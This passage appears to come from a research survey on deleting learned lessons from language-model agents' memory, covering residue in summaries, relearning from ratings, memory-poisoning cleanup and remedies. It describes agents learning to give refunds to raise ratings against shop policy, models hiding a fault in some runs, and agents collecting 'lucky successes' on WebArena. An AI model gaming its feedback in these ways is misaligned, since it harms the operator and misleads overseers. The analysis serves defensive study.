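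For some models, writing the note mattered more than having the experience available. When the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the transcripts of its ten sessions instead of its note, it hid the fault in under 1% of runs. Opus 4.7 hid it in 9%, slightly less often than with no memory. The transcripts clearly affected only Sonnet 4.6, which hid the fault in 45% of runs. If an operator deleted Sonnet 5's note but kept the transcripts, the behaviour would probably stop until the agent summarised them again.

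The notes can vary more when an interaction is less like an instruction. In a third experiment, the researchers used ten messages from users who wanted kindness after a painful event and ten from users who wanted strict criticism. About 92% of the notes about criticism contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48% of the notes about kindness. If an operator deleted a note that told the agent to go easy on a user's work, the same request for kindness might produce a note without that rule next time.

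*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports that the same experiences lead to different memories under different update schedules. Suppose the shop's agent wrote its refund note in an evening review, and the operator then wiped its memory and switched it to updating after every conversation. The time the agent originally took to learn the lesson would no longer be a good estimate of how long the lesson will take to return, even with the same model and the same customers. For a better estimate, the operator would have to start several new agents on the new schedule and record when each first writes the note.

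## Audits that separate a relearned lesson from one never fully removed

If new agents in the shop need 40 conversations on average to write the refund note, and an agent whose note the operator deleted writes it again after five, something probably survived the deletion. If each conversation has a 5% chance of providing a supporting observation, and the agent writes the note after two such observations, new evidence alone would bring the note back within five conversations only about 2% of the time.

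A slower return is harder to explain, because either new ratings or residue could have caused it. If an old summary restored the note, the operator has to find and delete the summary. If the agent relearned the lesson from new ratings, searching the files for copies won't help, and the operator has to change what the agent experiences or how it learns from it. Audits of deletion show that residue is common enough to check for before attributing the return to customers' ratings.

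### When users ask an agent to forget

Users often ask for a deletion in conversation and leave the agent to carry it out. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested this with 50 long synthetic dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something. Each dialogue has a twin in which small talk replaces the requests, so a system that never stored a fact gets no credit for forgetting it. They tested six memory systems and a setup without one, in which the language model receives the whole transcript. They ran each with up to three language models.

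No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). To pass, a system must have stored the information before the request, withhold it afterwards even when someone tries to extract it, remember unrelated facts, and still be able to learn similar ones. A request about one fact can involve 11 questions, so a system with an independent 80% chance of getting each one right would pass only about 9% of such requests.

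The results were also poor when Xie and colleagues asked directly about the information that the systems had been told to forget. Between 7.1% and 53.6% of the answers were correct, depending on the system and model. A correct answer usually meant reporting that the information was unavailable. The highest figure came from the plain model, which deletes nothing and can only follow the request in the transcript. But it also often answered that it didn't know facts that nobody had asked it to forget.

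Most of the memory systems could not delete a stored fact during the dialogue. The simplest one stores every message, including requests to forget, so a user who writes "Please forget that I had a routine physical examination in December 2024" gives it another copy of the fact. If the shop's operator told such an agent to forget that refunds raise ratings, the instruction itself would stay in memory as residue of the lesson.

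The memory system A-MEM writes a note for every message and can revise related notes when it adds a new one, but it cannot delete any. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, it correctly answered 33.0% of the questions about forgotten information. It scored 46.2% for requests about a single fact, the best of the six memory systems.

Overwriting suits requests to replace an old fact with a new one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value often remained in memory, and no system withheld it in more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it. In the shop, an agent told to replace "refund first" with "apologise first" might follow the new advice for weeks while the old advice remained in another note. If refunds then increased, the operator could easily mistake the old advice for a relearned lesson.

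Xie and colleagues also tested relearning, but with a new fact of the same type as the deleted one. After the deletion request, the user mentions a different graduate programme, for example, and the system has to remember it. The systems succeeded 71% to 100% of the time after one short dialogue. The test does not measure whether a deleted fact returns, but one would probably return just as easily if the user mentioned it again, since these systems seem to need only one statement to store a fact.

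### Copies in summaries and clues in other records

An operator who deletes records by hand does not need the agent to understand a request, but can still miss what the software derived from those records. To measure this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes in chat histories, deleted them in different ways, and then tried to get the agent to reproduce them. Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes the agent still reveals. They calculate it separately for original messages and for summaries, and report the higher figure.

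The table gives this score in percent for Gemma 3 12B with either of two memories, one that stores the messages and one that stores key facts extracted from them.

| Deletion mode | Messages stored | Key facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 79 | 21 |
| Code deleted from the original messages only | 0 | 21 |
| Original messages cleaned and summarised again | 0 | 0 |
| Code deleted from messages and summaries | 0 | 0 |
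| Code replaced everywhere with a redaction marker | 0 | 0 |

When the memory stored key facts, deleting the code from the original messages made no difference. The score was only 21% because the summaries had left out most of the codes before any deletion. All three methods that also changed the summaries reduced the score to zero, and the pattern was the same with GPT-4o-mini. The deletion test used only 50 chat histories.

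A lesson is more likely than a random code to survive summarization, because summaries are meant to keep useful general statements. So the refund advice could survive in the shop's weekly summary much more often than 21% of the time. A redaction marker may also work less well for a lesson, because the model could probably guess the missing words in "[REDACTED] first; ratings go up." It had no realistic chance of guessing a code from more than five billion possibilities.

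Even after every copy of a piece of information is deleted, an agent may be able to infer it from other records, as in the case of the chief financial officer's wife. *MemCut* measures how often this happens for 456 invented secrets. When the researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, a model could still identify the secret from the remaining related records 85% to 99% of the time. After they deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model, it could still do so 39% to 76% of the time.

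These rates apply when the researchers give the model the surviving records. Assistants recover far fewer secrets when they have to search for the records themselves. In a memory that stored individual messages, they recovered 8% to 11% of the secrets after the larger cleanup, compared with 41% to 46% when they were given the records.

An agent can thus appear to have forgotten a lesson because its search misses the relevant records. In the shop, a complaint with unusual wording might retrieve an old refund conversation two months after the operator deleted the note. The agent could then write the advice again from that conversation, so even a long delay does not prove that recent ratings caused the advice to return.

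### Comparing a deleted secret with one the agent never received

Researchers can test whether an agent's knowledge comes from a deleted record by comparing the agent with one that never had the record. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *AfterDeleteBench*. In one version of an invented user's history, the user tells the agent a secret code, the software writes a summary of the memory, and the researchers delete the original message. In the other version, a neutral message replaces the secret and everything else is the same. Both agents then answer questions about the code.

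The summary joins the stored messages, so it contains the exact code. Deleting the message leaves the summary unchanged. With Qwen2.5-7B, one direct question recovered the code in 136 of 200 cases, and in 128 of another 200 that used unfamiliar kinds of codes and wording. Agents that had never received the code produced it in none of the 400 matching cases.

When the memory contained only the original messages and no summary, deletion left nothing to recover. Saleh and colleagues also tested a wider deletion that removes every summary based on the deleted message and rebuilds it from the remaining messages. Recovery fell to zero in every case they tested. But their software had a complete record of which messages went into which summary. A real memory system may have an incomplete record, and the deletion would then miss some summaries based on the deleted message.

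Rewording made little difference to how often the agent revealed the secret. The direct question recovered the code in 68.0% of cases in the first set and 64.0% in the second, and a paraphrased question recovered it in 65.5% and 66.0%. When several messages had restated the secret in different words, the direct question still recovered it in 38 of 50 cases in the first set and 36 of 50 in the second.

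In another test, the memory held the code's three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out one part, no model produced the complete code, although most replies still revealed the other two parts. The refund lesson could survive in a similar way if one note read "Customers with late parcels mostly want their money back" and another read "Open with what the customer wants most."

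#### A filter that blocks the deleted value

Saleh and colleagues then tested whether recovered information returns to memory. After each successful recovery, the benchmark's software tried to store the code again, and a new session tested whether the agent still knew it. In some runs, a filter compared each proposed entry with a protected fingerprint of the deleted value and rejected exact matches. The table shows Qwen's results in the first set as percentages of 200 cases, using a short script of questions instead of a single question.

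| Deletion and filter | Recovered | Stored again | Recovered in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message deleted, no filter | 73.5 | 73.5 | 51.0 |
| Message deleted, filter on | 73.5 | 0 | 68.0 |
| Message and derived summaries deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter stopped every attempt to store the code again, but the agent could still read it in the old summary. The column for stored codes does not show how often an agent would choose to write one back, because the benchmark's software controlled that step.

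The answer format probably explains why measured recovery in the new session was 68% with the filter and only 51% without it. The model was told to put its answer in one field, but the scoring program checked another. In a follow-up with the same format, all 76 replies contained the code, whether or not the software had stored it again. The program counted 72 of them as correct with the filter on and only 55 with it off.

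With matching formats, Qwen recovered the code in 76 of 76 cases when the software stored it again and in 64 of 76 when the filter blocked this. Storing it again made little or no consistent difference for the other two models. Before Saleh and colleagues corrected the format, the program scored those two models at zero, although about three quarters of their replies in one set contained the code. An operator should therefore read a sample of the agent's replies as well as run an automatic search.

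The filter would be of little use against the refund note. It blocks only exact matches, down to capital letters and spaces, so if it blocked "Offer a refund first", the agent could still write "Lead with compensation". Saleh and colleagues did not test paraphrases of a deleted secret. They did test 20 harmless entries similar to a protected value, including some with one character changed, and the filter accepted all of them. That is the right behaviour for codes, where changing one character makes a different code.

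Any information recovered in this benchmark is residue, because no new evidence about the secret arrives after the deletion. Comparison with an agent that never had the information is also simpler for a secret than for a lesson. An agent that never received a random code is very unlikely to produce it, but one that never had the refund note may still give refunds because of its training, or learn to give them from new ratings. The benchmark has no agent that keeps the secret, so it cannot be used to measure how much the deletion reduced recovery. Chen and colleagues included such an agent, which is how they could tell that deleting only the original messages had achieved nothing.

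### Scores for cleaning a poisoned memory

Security researchers study a related problem, in which someone plants harmful entries in an agent's memory. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,227 hand-checked cases of such entries, which can arrive through ordinary interaction and affect the agent's behaviour later. After a cleanup, an operator needs to know whether the entries are gone and whether they will return.

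Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes a benchmark called PurgeBench that includes both questions in one score. It plants 30 harmful entries in a memory, applies a cleanup method and calculates

score = [2EU / (E + U)] × R

where E measures how completely the method removed the harmful entries, U how much useful memory remains, and R how well the memory resists their re-emergence. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of E and U, which is low if either is low. A method that deletes nothing scores zero because E is zero, and a wipe scores zero because U is zero.

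The best of seven methods deleted entries according to their recorded source and scored 0.64. The score multiplies the balance between removal and usefulness by resistance to re-emergence, so 0.64 could mean 0.8 on each, or a balance of 0.64 with no re-emergence. Munirathinam does not give the separate values, and acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation on a self-built benchmark.

Munirathinam also does not say how PurgeBench tests re-emergence or whether the agent receives new experience before the test. If the test only searches or queries the cleaned memory, R measures residue. If the agent first handles new tasks that support the deleted entries, R also reflects relearning. The shop's operator could therefore learn little from a high score about whether the refund note will return while customers keep rewarding refunds.

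The winning method would also have trouble finding the refund note, because it deletes entries from untrusted sources and the agent wrote the note itself after reading genuine ratings. No automatic method except a destructive one could remove harmful instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate entries. The refund advice could be in such an entry, such as "Parcels to the islands take ten days, so refund first."

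### An experiment to find the cause

To tell a relearned lesson from one never fully removed, the shop would have to vary the deletion and the evidence independently. Because the agent's memory consists of text, the shop can make many copies of an agent that has learned the refund note and delete the note from half of them. Within each half, some copies continue to receive ratings and the rest receive none. New agents that have never had the note, again with and without ratings, provide the baseline.

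All the agents handle complaints from the same source for 300 conversations. Without ratings, each conversation must also end with the agent's reply, because a customer's "Thanks, that's perfect" after a refund is also evidence. The operator tracks the note and the refunds, as before. The table shows idealised results if only one cause is at work, using the earlier shares of 70% with the note and 20% for a new agent.

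| Agent | Ratings | Refunds at the end if residue is the cause | Refunds at the end if new evidence is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note kept | Continue | 70% | 70% |
| Note kept | Stop | 70% | 70% |
| Note deleted | Continue | 70% | 70% |
| Note deleted | Stop | 70% | 20% |
| Never had the note | Continue | 20% | 70% |
| Never had the note | Stop | 20% | 20% |

The agent in the real shop corresponds to the third row, where residue and relearning produce the same result. The fourth row shows whether the lesson can return without new evidence. If it does, and new agents without ratings stay at 20%, the cause is residue. The fifth row shows whether an agent with no residue can learn the lesson from the ratings. If new agents with ratings learn to give refunds and edited agents without ratings do not, the edited agents that still receive ratings have most likely relearned the lesson.

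The agents that keep the note guard against two mistakes. One is attributing unrelated changes, such as a shift to vouchers, to the deletion. These agents reveal such changes, as the sham does in Li's simulation. The other is taking a low share among the edited agents without ratings as evidence that the residue is gone. Stopping the ratings could make agents give fewer refunds even with the note in place, so the low share might only mean that the note has little effect without ratings.

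Both causes can operate at once. Suppose that residue alone brings the note back within 300 conversations in a share a of the copies, and new evidence alone does so in a share c. If the two work independently, the note should return in a share

a + c − ac

of the edited copies that receive ratings. With a = 20% and c = 60%, that is 68%. A result of 90% would suggest that residue also helps the agent learn from new ratings, for instance because an old refund conversation supplies one of the two observations it needs.

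Residue of this kind might never restore the note without ratings, but in the earlier model it would halve the mean return time, from 40 conversations to 20. With 20 copies in each group, all followed until they wrote the note, comparing the means would detect this difference roughly 70% of the time. Twenty copies are also too few to rule out occasional residue. If none of the 20 edited copies without ratings wrote the note again, the true chance of a copy doing so could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

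The copies should not serve the same customers. A customer who received a refund from one copy might ask another for the same treatment, which would spread the lesson between groups. The operator could assign each customer to one copy at random or use simulated customers, as Shao and colleagues did.

A smaller version of the experiment takes only an evening. Right after deleting the note, the operator copies the agent, gives the copy no new conversations and runs the usual evening review several times. If the copy writes the refund advice again, it must have drawn on what was left in memory or on the model's training. Giving the same review instructions to a new agent with an empty memory can help show which. If the copy does not write the advice, traces of it may still be in memory, because the agent might retrieve an old transcript only when a relevant complaint arrives.

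## Tests of ways to make a deletion last

If new ratings keep bringing the refund note back, the shop's operator would have to delete it every four conversations, at the rates assumed earlier, to keep it out of the file 90% of the time. A filter that blocks the note's exact wording would miss a reworded version such as "Lead with compensation". A more lasting remedy has to change some step from the customer's rating to the agent's next refund, such as what the model reads when it writes notes, how much evidence it needs, or the rating itself. Researchers have tested several such changes, but none deleted a lesson and compared how long it took to return with and without the change, so applying their results to deletion takes some inference.

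### Changing what the lesson writer sees

*Hippo* describes a case from WebArena, a set of simulated websites on which agents carry out tasks. One task, on a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, asked which repositories with more than 100 stars the user had contributed to. The correct answer was "N/A". In an early version of the system, the model that wrote the lessons had access to this reference answer, and it wrote a lesson advising agents to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The advice is correct in itself, but agents on three related tasks retrieved it and answered "N/A" when the correct answers named repositories. They failed all eight attempts at each task.

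In a later version, the researchers withheld the reference answer from the writer and stopped using lucky successes as examples of good work. The writer now produced a procedure: open the list of projects, select the user's own, sort by stars and check the counts. Agents succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks and at a fourth, related task. The researchers caution that two things changed at once, so the comparison does not show which made the difference.

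A lucky success is an attempt that the scoring program accepts even though the agent's work does not justify the answer. On WebArena, an agent can stop early, return nothing and still get full marks when the reference answer is "N/A". *Hippo* uses a separate model call, the judge, to look for such cases. The judge flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted attempts, and in 192 of those the agent had given no answer to a question whose reference included "N/A". Two people checked a sample of 200 accepted attempts. They reached the same firm verdict on 194, and the judge agreed with them on 183 of those. Replacing the judge with plain success and failure labels lowered success rates by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points on the five websites, but this also removed the judge's written diagnoses of failed attempts.

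A five-star rating for an unnecessary refund is also a lucky success from the operator's point of view. A judge that knew the shop's refund policy could stop such conversations from counting as evidence for the note. The operator would have to supply the policy, because a judge that saw only the rating would approve the refund. The WebArena judge had similar help, since it received the reference answers and the official results.

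The shop could also hide the ratings from the model that writes the notes. But that model would still read the customers' thanks, and it would lose the ratings as evidence for lessons the operator wants. Hidden information can also leak. The writer in *Hippo* no longer has a field with the reference answer, but it reads the judge's diagnoses, and one recorded diagnosis of a wrong answer included the exact sum the answer required. In the shop, a comment such as "the customer was delighted with the quick refund" would reveal about as much as the five stars.

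Showing the model that writes the lessons several attempts at once can also help. When the model in *Hippo* summarised each attempt separately and kept every lesson, agents succeeded on 61.3% of WebArena tasks, compared with 64.2% without memory. When it compared eight attempts at the same task before writing, they succeeded on 70.1%. Under the instructions for learning from a single failure, the model must also avoid blanket bans such as "never use X" and state what to verify instead. After an outage, it might write "check that the tracking tool responds", which would not stop the agent from using the tool again.

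The main drawback is the need for extra attempts, since a shop can't answer the same complaint eight times. With eight attempts per task in both conditions, adding the memory system raised the estimated cost from $1.93 to $2.17 per task. Even if a shop could make the extra attempts, comparing them would not remove the refund note, because replies that open with a refund do earn better ratings.

### Requiring more evidence before a lesson is stored

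*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a memory that stores a rule after one proposal with a memory that needs two. Agents traded in a simulated market over five learning episodes, and after each episode the model could propose a rule with conditions, a strategy and an instruction. In the memory that needed two proposals, a rule stayed pending and unused until the model proposed one with the same conditions and strategy after another episode.

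The table shows the results on test episodes, compared with an agent that kept no memory. The score is the trading return minus penalties for breaking limits. For the last two rows, Lin and colleagues reversed a relation in the market after the third learning episode. They then measured how much the score on the new market improved, beyond any change in the score of the agent without memory.

| Test | One proposal needed | Two proposals needed |
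|---|---|---|
| Similar new episodes | −0.460 | −0.036 |
| New episodes with a changed setup | −0.166 | +0.062 |
| Improvement after one episode of the reversed relation | +0.471 | −0.031 |
| Improvement after two episodes of the reversed relation | +0.716 | −0.180 |

Rules stored after a single proposal made the agent worse on new episodes, and rules that needed two proposals made little difference. Likewise, switching the memory off during the test improved the score by 0.208 when rules needed one proposal and reduced it by 0.127 when they needed two.

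The lower threshold looks better after the reversal, but Lin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on adaptation for any method after correcting for multiple comparisons. Just before the agent with the lower threshold met the reversed relation, it scored 0.628 below the agent without memory. Two episodes later, it scored 0.088 above that agent. Much of its improvement may therefore have been recovery from bad rules.

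Five episodes is also a short test for a memory that needs two matching proposals to store a rule. After the reversal, the agent with the higher threshold could not normally store a replacement rule until the second episode. It could drop an old rule sooner, because the model could invalidate a rule without a second proposal.

A threshold delays a well-supported lesson but can keep out one that arises by chance. Suppose the shop's agent counts supporting observations in blocks of 100 conversations and resets the count after each block. The refund note gets about five per block. A false lesson, for example that customers prefer replies without their first name, gets one by coincidence every 500 conversations. The table shows the probability that the agent writes each lesson if the observations are independent.

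| Observations needed | Refund note, within 100 conversations | False lesson, within 100 | False lesson, within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 18% | 86% |
| 2 | 96% | 2% | 16% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.1% | 1% |

Raising the threshold from one to three nearly eliminates the false lesson but hardly affects the refund note, which the agent will almost certainly write within a few hundred conversations. This result depends on restarting the count from zero. If the agent kept every observation, it would still write the false lesson, after 1,500 conversations on average instead of 500.

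Observations in a real shop are not always independent. If the tracking tool breaks for an afternoon, the agent may see three failures within an hour and write a false note despite the threshold. Counting at most one observation per day would help prevent this. But any such rule also delays useful lessons, and the agent may never store a true lesson about something that happens twice a year.

An operator who deletes a lesson also has to clear any pending proposals for it, which would otherwise count towards the threshold.

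### Cleaning records before the agent summarises them

An agent that summarizes its conversations can retain a lesson in words that no longer resemble the original. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this effect using hostility in simulated online discussions. The first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive, and the later agents had neutral instructions. Each later agent read a running summary of the discussion and the message it was answering. A classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a warning.

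Every summary passed the classifier, even when the discussion began with hostility. But messages agents wrote after reading a summary averaged 0.141 in discussions with a hostile first agent and 0.001 in the others. In one of the paper's examples, a summary might describe a discussion that "has become heated", which contains no insult but can still set the tone for the next reply.

The researchers then tried cleaning at different points in 200 pairs of discussions with GPT-4o-mini. In the table, the overall gap is the difference in average toxicity between the later messages of hostile and constructive discussions. The hidden gap is the same difference, but only for messages written after the agent read a summary that passed the classifier.

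| Cleaning | Overall gap | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Finished summary rewritten | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Toxic messages redacted before summarising | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Toxic messages rewritten before summarising | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Cleaning the messages before the model summarised them almost closed the hidden gap, while rewriting the finished summary left more than half of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system should clean messages before summarising them.

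The order may not explain the whole difference. Redacting a hostile message early also removes it from the discussion, so the next agent no longer reads it directly, whereas rewriting only the summary leaves the message there for that agent to read. When the researchers hid the message and left the summaries uncleaned, the hidden gap was 0.097, so summaries carry some hostility on their own.

The evidence from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, is weaker. Its hidden gap was only 0.015 before any cleaning, with a standard error of 0.008. Cleaning the memory alone reduced it to 0.003, cleaning the transcript alone to 0.005, and doing both to 0.001. These differences are too small to show whether cleaning the memory or the transcript works better.

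The shop's equivalent would be to remove whatever supports the refund lesson from each day's conversations before the model writes its weekly summary. This suits lessons that survive in summaries, and it keeps working on new conversations. But the cleaning software has to identify what to remove, which is harder for unnecessary refunds than for toxicity. A toxicity classifier can look for hostile language, but a conversation with an unnecessary refund reads like good customer service. Removing every mention of a refund would be easy but harmful, because the agent would no longer know which customers had already received their money. Removing only the ratings would preserve those facts, but the agent would also lose the other lessons it learns from ratings.

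### Retiring a lesson along with the reason

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, argue against erasing lessons at all. An agent that keeps every rule will act on outdated ones when its environment changes. But if a rule that has stopped working is deleted, the agent has to relearn it when the old conditions return, as the home robot had to relearn where the glass was during a second illness.

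Their system instead retires a rule by removing it from the text the agent reads when it acts, while keeping the rule and a log of the episodes in which it helped or did harm. One model call evaluates the agent's results, another adds the evaluations to the logs and proposes new rules, and a third decides which rules to retire. With the log, the system can avoid proposing an equivalent rule under another name and can detect when changed conditions make the old rule useful again.

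Cui and colleagues had the system use charts to predict the prices of five large American stocks over the next five days. The agent learned from 2013 to 2016 data, and they tested it on 2017 data. It predicted the direction correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% without memory. Keeping every rule reduced accuracy to 46.3%, and rewriting rules in place gave 51.1%.

This result supports managing rules over just collecting them, but it does not show that retiring a rule is better than deleting it. The full system also had evidence logs and higher-level guidance on combining rules, and the researchers did not test a version that kept those features but erased retired rules. The test also covered only one year, in a mostly rising market.

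A retired entry for the refund note might read: "Withdrawn: 'Offer a refund first.' Ratings do go up, but the shop loses money on refunds that its policy does not require." When the model reviews the day's conversations and again finds that offering refunds first raises ratings, it can read why the operator rejected the advice. This could also stop it from writing the same advice in other words, such as "Lead with compensation", which a filter for exact wording would miss.

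The entry also contains the whole lesson. An agent told to earn high ratings may read that refunds raise them and treat that first half of the entry as a tip. In *Feedback That Backfires*, seeing a failed tool call made small models more likely to repeat it, even with the error message attached. Cui and colleagues' system reduces this danger by hiding retired rules from the acting agent. In the shop, only the evening review should read the withdrawn entry, and the software should keep it out of searches during conversations.

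Later updates must also keep the reason in the entry. If one shortens the entry to "Ratings go up with refunds", the operator's attempt to suppress the lesson will have restored it. The nightly updates in the home-robot study lost an explanation in much the same way. A log that the model can add to but not rewrite would prevent this.

The evidence log creates a further difficulty. It records whether a rule improved the outcome, and by that measure the refund rule succeeds every day. A system that restores retired rules when the evidence favours them would therefore restore this one, unless the operator marked the reason for retiring it as a decision that ratings cannot overturn.

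To test how these effects balance, the shop could delete the note from three groups of copies. It would then add the withdrawn entry to the evening review in one group, add it to every conversation in another, and leave it out of the third. If the idea itself encourages refunds, copies that see the entry in every conversation should give more refunds than copies that never see it.

### Pruning by measured usefulness

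Xiong and colleagues had software decide which records to delete. Besides the rule that removes records with poor average results, they tested one that removes records the agent has rarely retrieved during a recent period. The table shows percentage scores on two tasks: answering questions about health records, and predicting a car's path in recordings of real driving. A predicted path counts as successful if it stays close to the recorded one. These results are from tests with the strict evaluator, which compared outputs with correct answers.

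| Deletion rule | Health records: correct | Records left | Driving: successful | Records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 1,012 | 50.9 | 1,178 |
| Rarely retrieved | 39.0 | 302 | 50.9 | 467 |
| Poor average results | 42.7 | 784 | 51.8 | 846 |
| Both rules | 42.9 | 248 | 49.8 | 323 |

Deleting rarely retrieved records saved a lot of space with almost no loss of performance. Deleting records with poor results improved performance on the health records task and slightly on the driving task. The formula for combining the two rules would delete a record only if both rules selected it, but the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, so the software presumably deleted records that either rule selected.

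The rule based on results appears to work by removing examples that look relevant but do not help, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement to this. On health records, the questions in the deleted and retained examples were about equally similar to the new questions, but the agent's answers resembled the deleted answers much less than the retained ones.

Such deletions have a good chance of lasting because the same evaluator also decides what enters the memory. If the agent makes a similar mistake on a later task, a strict evaluator will keep it out of the memory. With the weaker evaluator, whose judgements were unreliable, deleting records with poor results reduced success on the driving task from 37.0% to 34.0% and hurt performance more on the network-intrusion task.

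By contrast, feedback supports the refund note. If usefulness is measured by ratings, conversations with refunds have the best average results in the memory. The agent also retrieves them often, so both rules would keep them. The software would instead delete conversations in which an apology or an explanation earned three stars, leaving examples that favour refunds more strongly than before. A more accurate measure of customer satisfaction would make no difference, because the ratings already accurately reflect what customers like.

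Pruning could work for the shop only if the operator changed how usefulness is measured. If each record's score were its rating minus the cost of any unnecessary refund, the same rule would remove the refund conversations and keep the explanations. The operator would then be deciding in advance what the feedback should reward, rather than relying on the agent's feedback to find bad lessons.

### Changing the reward or the environment

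Indirect evidence suggests that a deletion should last if the agent's experiences are also changed so that they no longer teach the lesson. In Li's simulation, deleted material that appeared only during the warm-up never came back. But nobody appears to have tested this in a language agent by deleting a lesson, changing the reward and then tracking whether the lesson returned.

The size of the change matters. Suppose 20% of complaints deserve a refund under the shop's policy, and a refund raises the average rating in those cases by 3 stars. In the other 80%, an unnecessary refund raises it by 0.7 stars. If the software subtracts one point for every refund, an unnecessary refund then lowers the score by 0.3, while a justified one raises it by 2. An agent that can tell the two kinds of complaint apart will learn the policy the operator wants.

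An agent that learns only a general rule will not. Over all complaints, a refund raises the rating by an average of

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.16

stars, which is more than the penalty of one point. "Offer a refund first" would therefore still look like good advice. A penalty of 1.5 would make the general rule unprofitable and leave justified refunds worthwhile. With a penalty above 3, the agent would have reason to write a new unwanted lesson, that it should never refund anybody.

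Penalising only unnecessary refunds would be more precise, but someone would have to identify them. Customer ratings cannot do this, for the same reason that they taught the lesson. A penalty based on the shop's accounts, or on a sample of conversations checked by staff, would add the missing information, but it would take staff time and delay the agent's score.

The operator can also leave the reward alone and restrict the action. The refund tool could refuse any payment that the policy does not allow, or send it to a member of staff. The note might still return, but the agent could no longer make those payments on its own. This protection doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence in its memory. Some customers would wait longer, however, and an agent that still receives high ratings for generosity might learn to offer vouchers or free shipping instead, or to make promises that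 the shop can't keep.

With either change, the operator still has to delete the old note and the conversations behind it.

### When the returning lesson is true

One objection to all of these remedies is that a lesson may return because it is correct. If the tracking tool does fail for foreign parcels and an operator keeps deleting the note about it, the agent has to rediscover the fault each time while customers wait. On the simulated island, the agent that lost rock-shattering built far fewer towers, and a remedy that also kept it from relearning the technique would have made that loss permanent.

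Measures that keep out bad lessons also keep out good ones. Lin and colleagues compared a system that freely accepted updates to an agent's instructions with one that required evidence of improvement and limited losses on earlier cases. With these safeguards, harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the system missed a better update 16.5% of the time, which never happened without them. The system with safeguards was no better at predicting which updates would help on new tasks, and it reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer changes.

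In one of their examples, this happened after the environment changed. The model proposed instructions that raised the score on a new market task by 12.1 points but lowered it on an earlier task. The safeguard rejected them because of the earlier task, although the relation that had made the old behaviour profitable no longer held. An operator who blocks a returning lesson because it was wrong last year could make the same mistake.

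When a deleted lesson returns, the operator therefore has reason to check whether it is true. Its return does not prove that it is, because an agent that needs little evidence to write a note can repeatedly write a false one after isolated failures. The operator can check the note about the tracking tool by calling the tool on 20 foreign parcels and counting how often it works. If the note is right, the operator should repair the tool or leave the note in place.

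The same check does not settle what to do about the refund note. The note contains a claim, that refunds raise ratings, and an instruction, to offer one first. The claim is true and the operator may accept it, but the instruction is objectionable because it raises ratings at the shop's expense. Other accurate lessons have the same problem. The users in *The Memory Trap* had said that they did not want the agent to check with them, but that does not make it acceptable to open confidential files without asking. Nor is it acceptable to send a patient with a gunshot wound home to rest, even if patients give better ratings to a doctor who tells them not to worry.

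Blocking such a lesson makes the agent do worse on the measure it learned the lesson from. The shop's ratings will probably fall, and the operator has to accept that or find another way to satisfy customers. Where possible, the operator can keep the accurate part of the lesson and change the advice. The revised lesson could read, "Customers rate refunds highly. Give one only when the policy allows it." That would preserve useful knowledge, though the agent might still follow the incentive and ignore the restriction.

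The operator may also be wrong about which lessons are unwanted. If customers reward refunds because half of the parcels arrive two weeks late, the note's return is evidence of a delivery problem. A remedy that suppresses the note unread would hide that problem from the operator, who could fix it.
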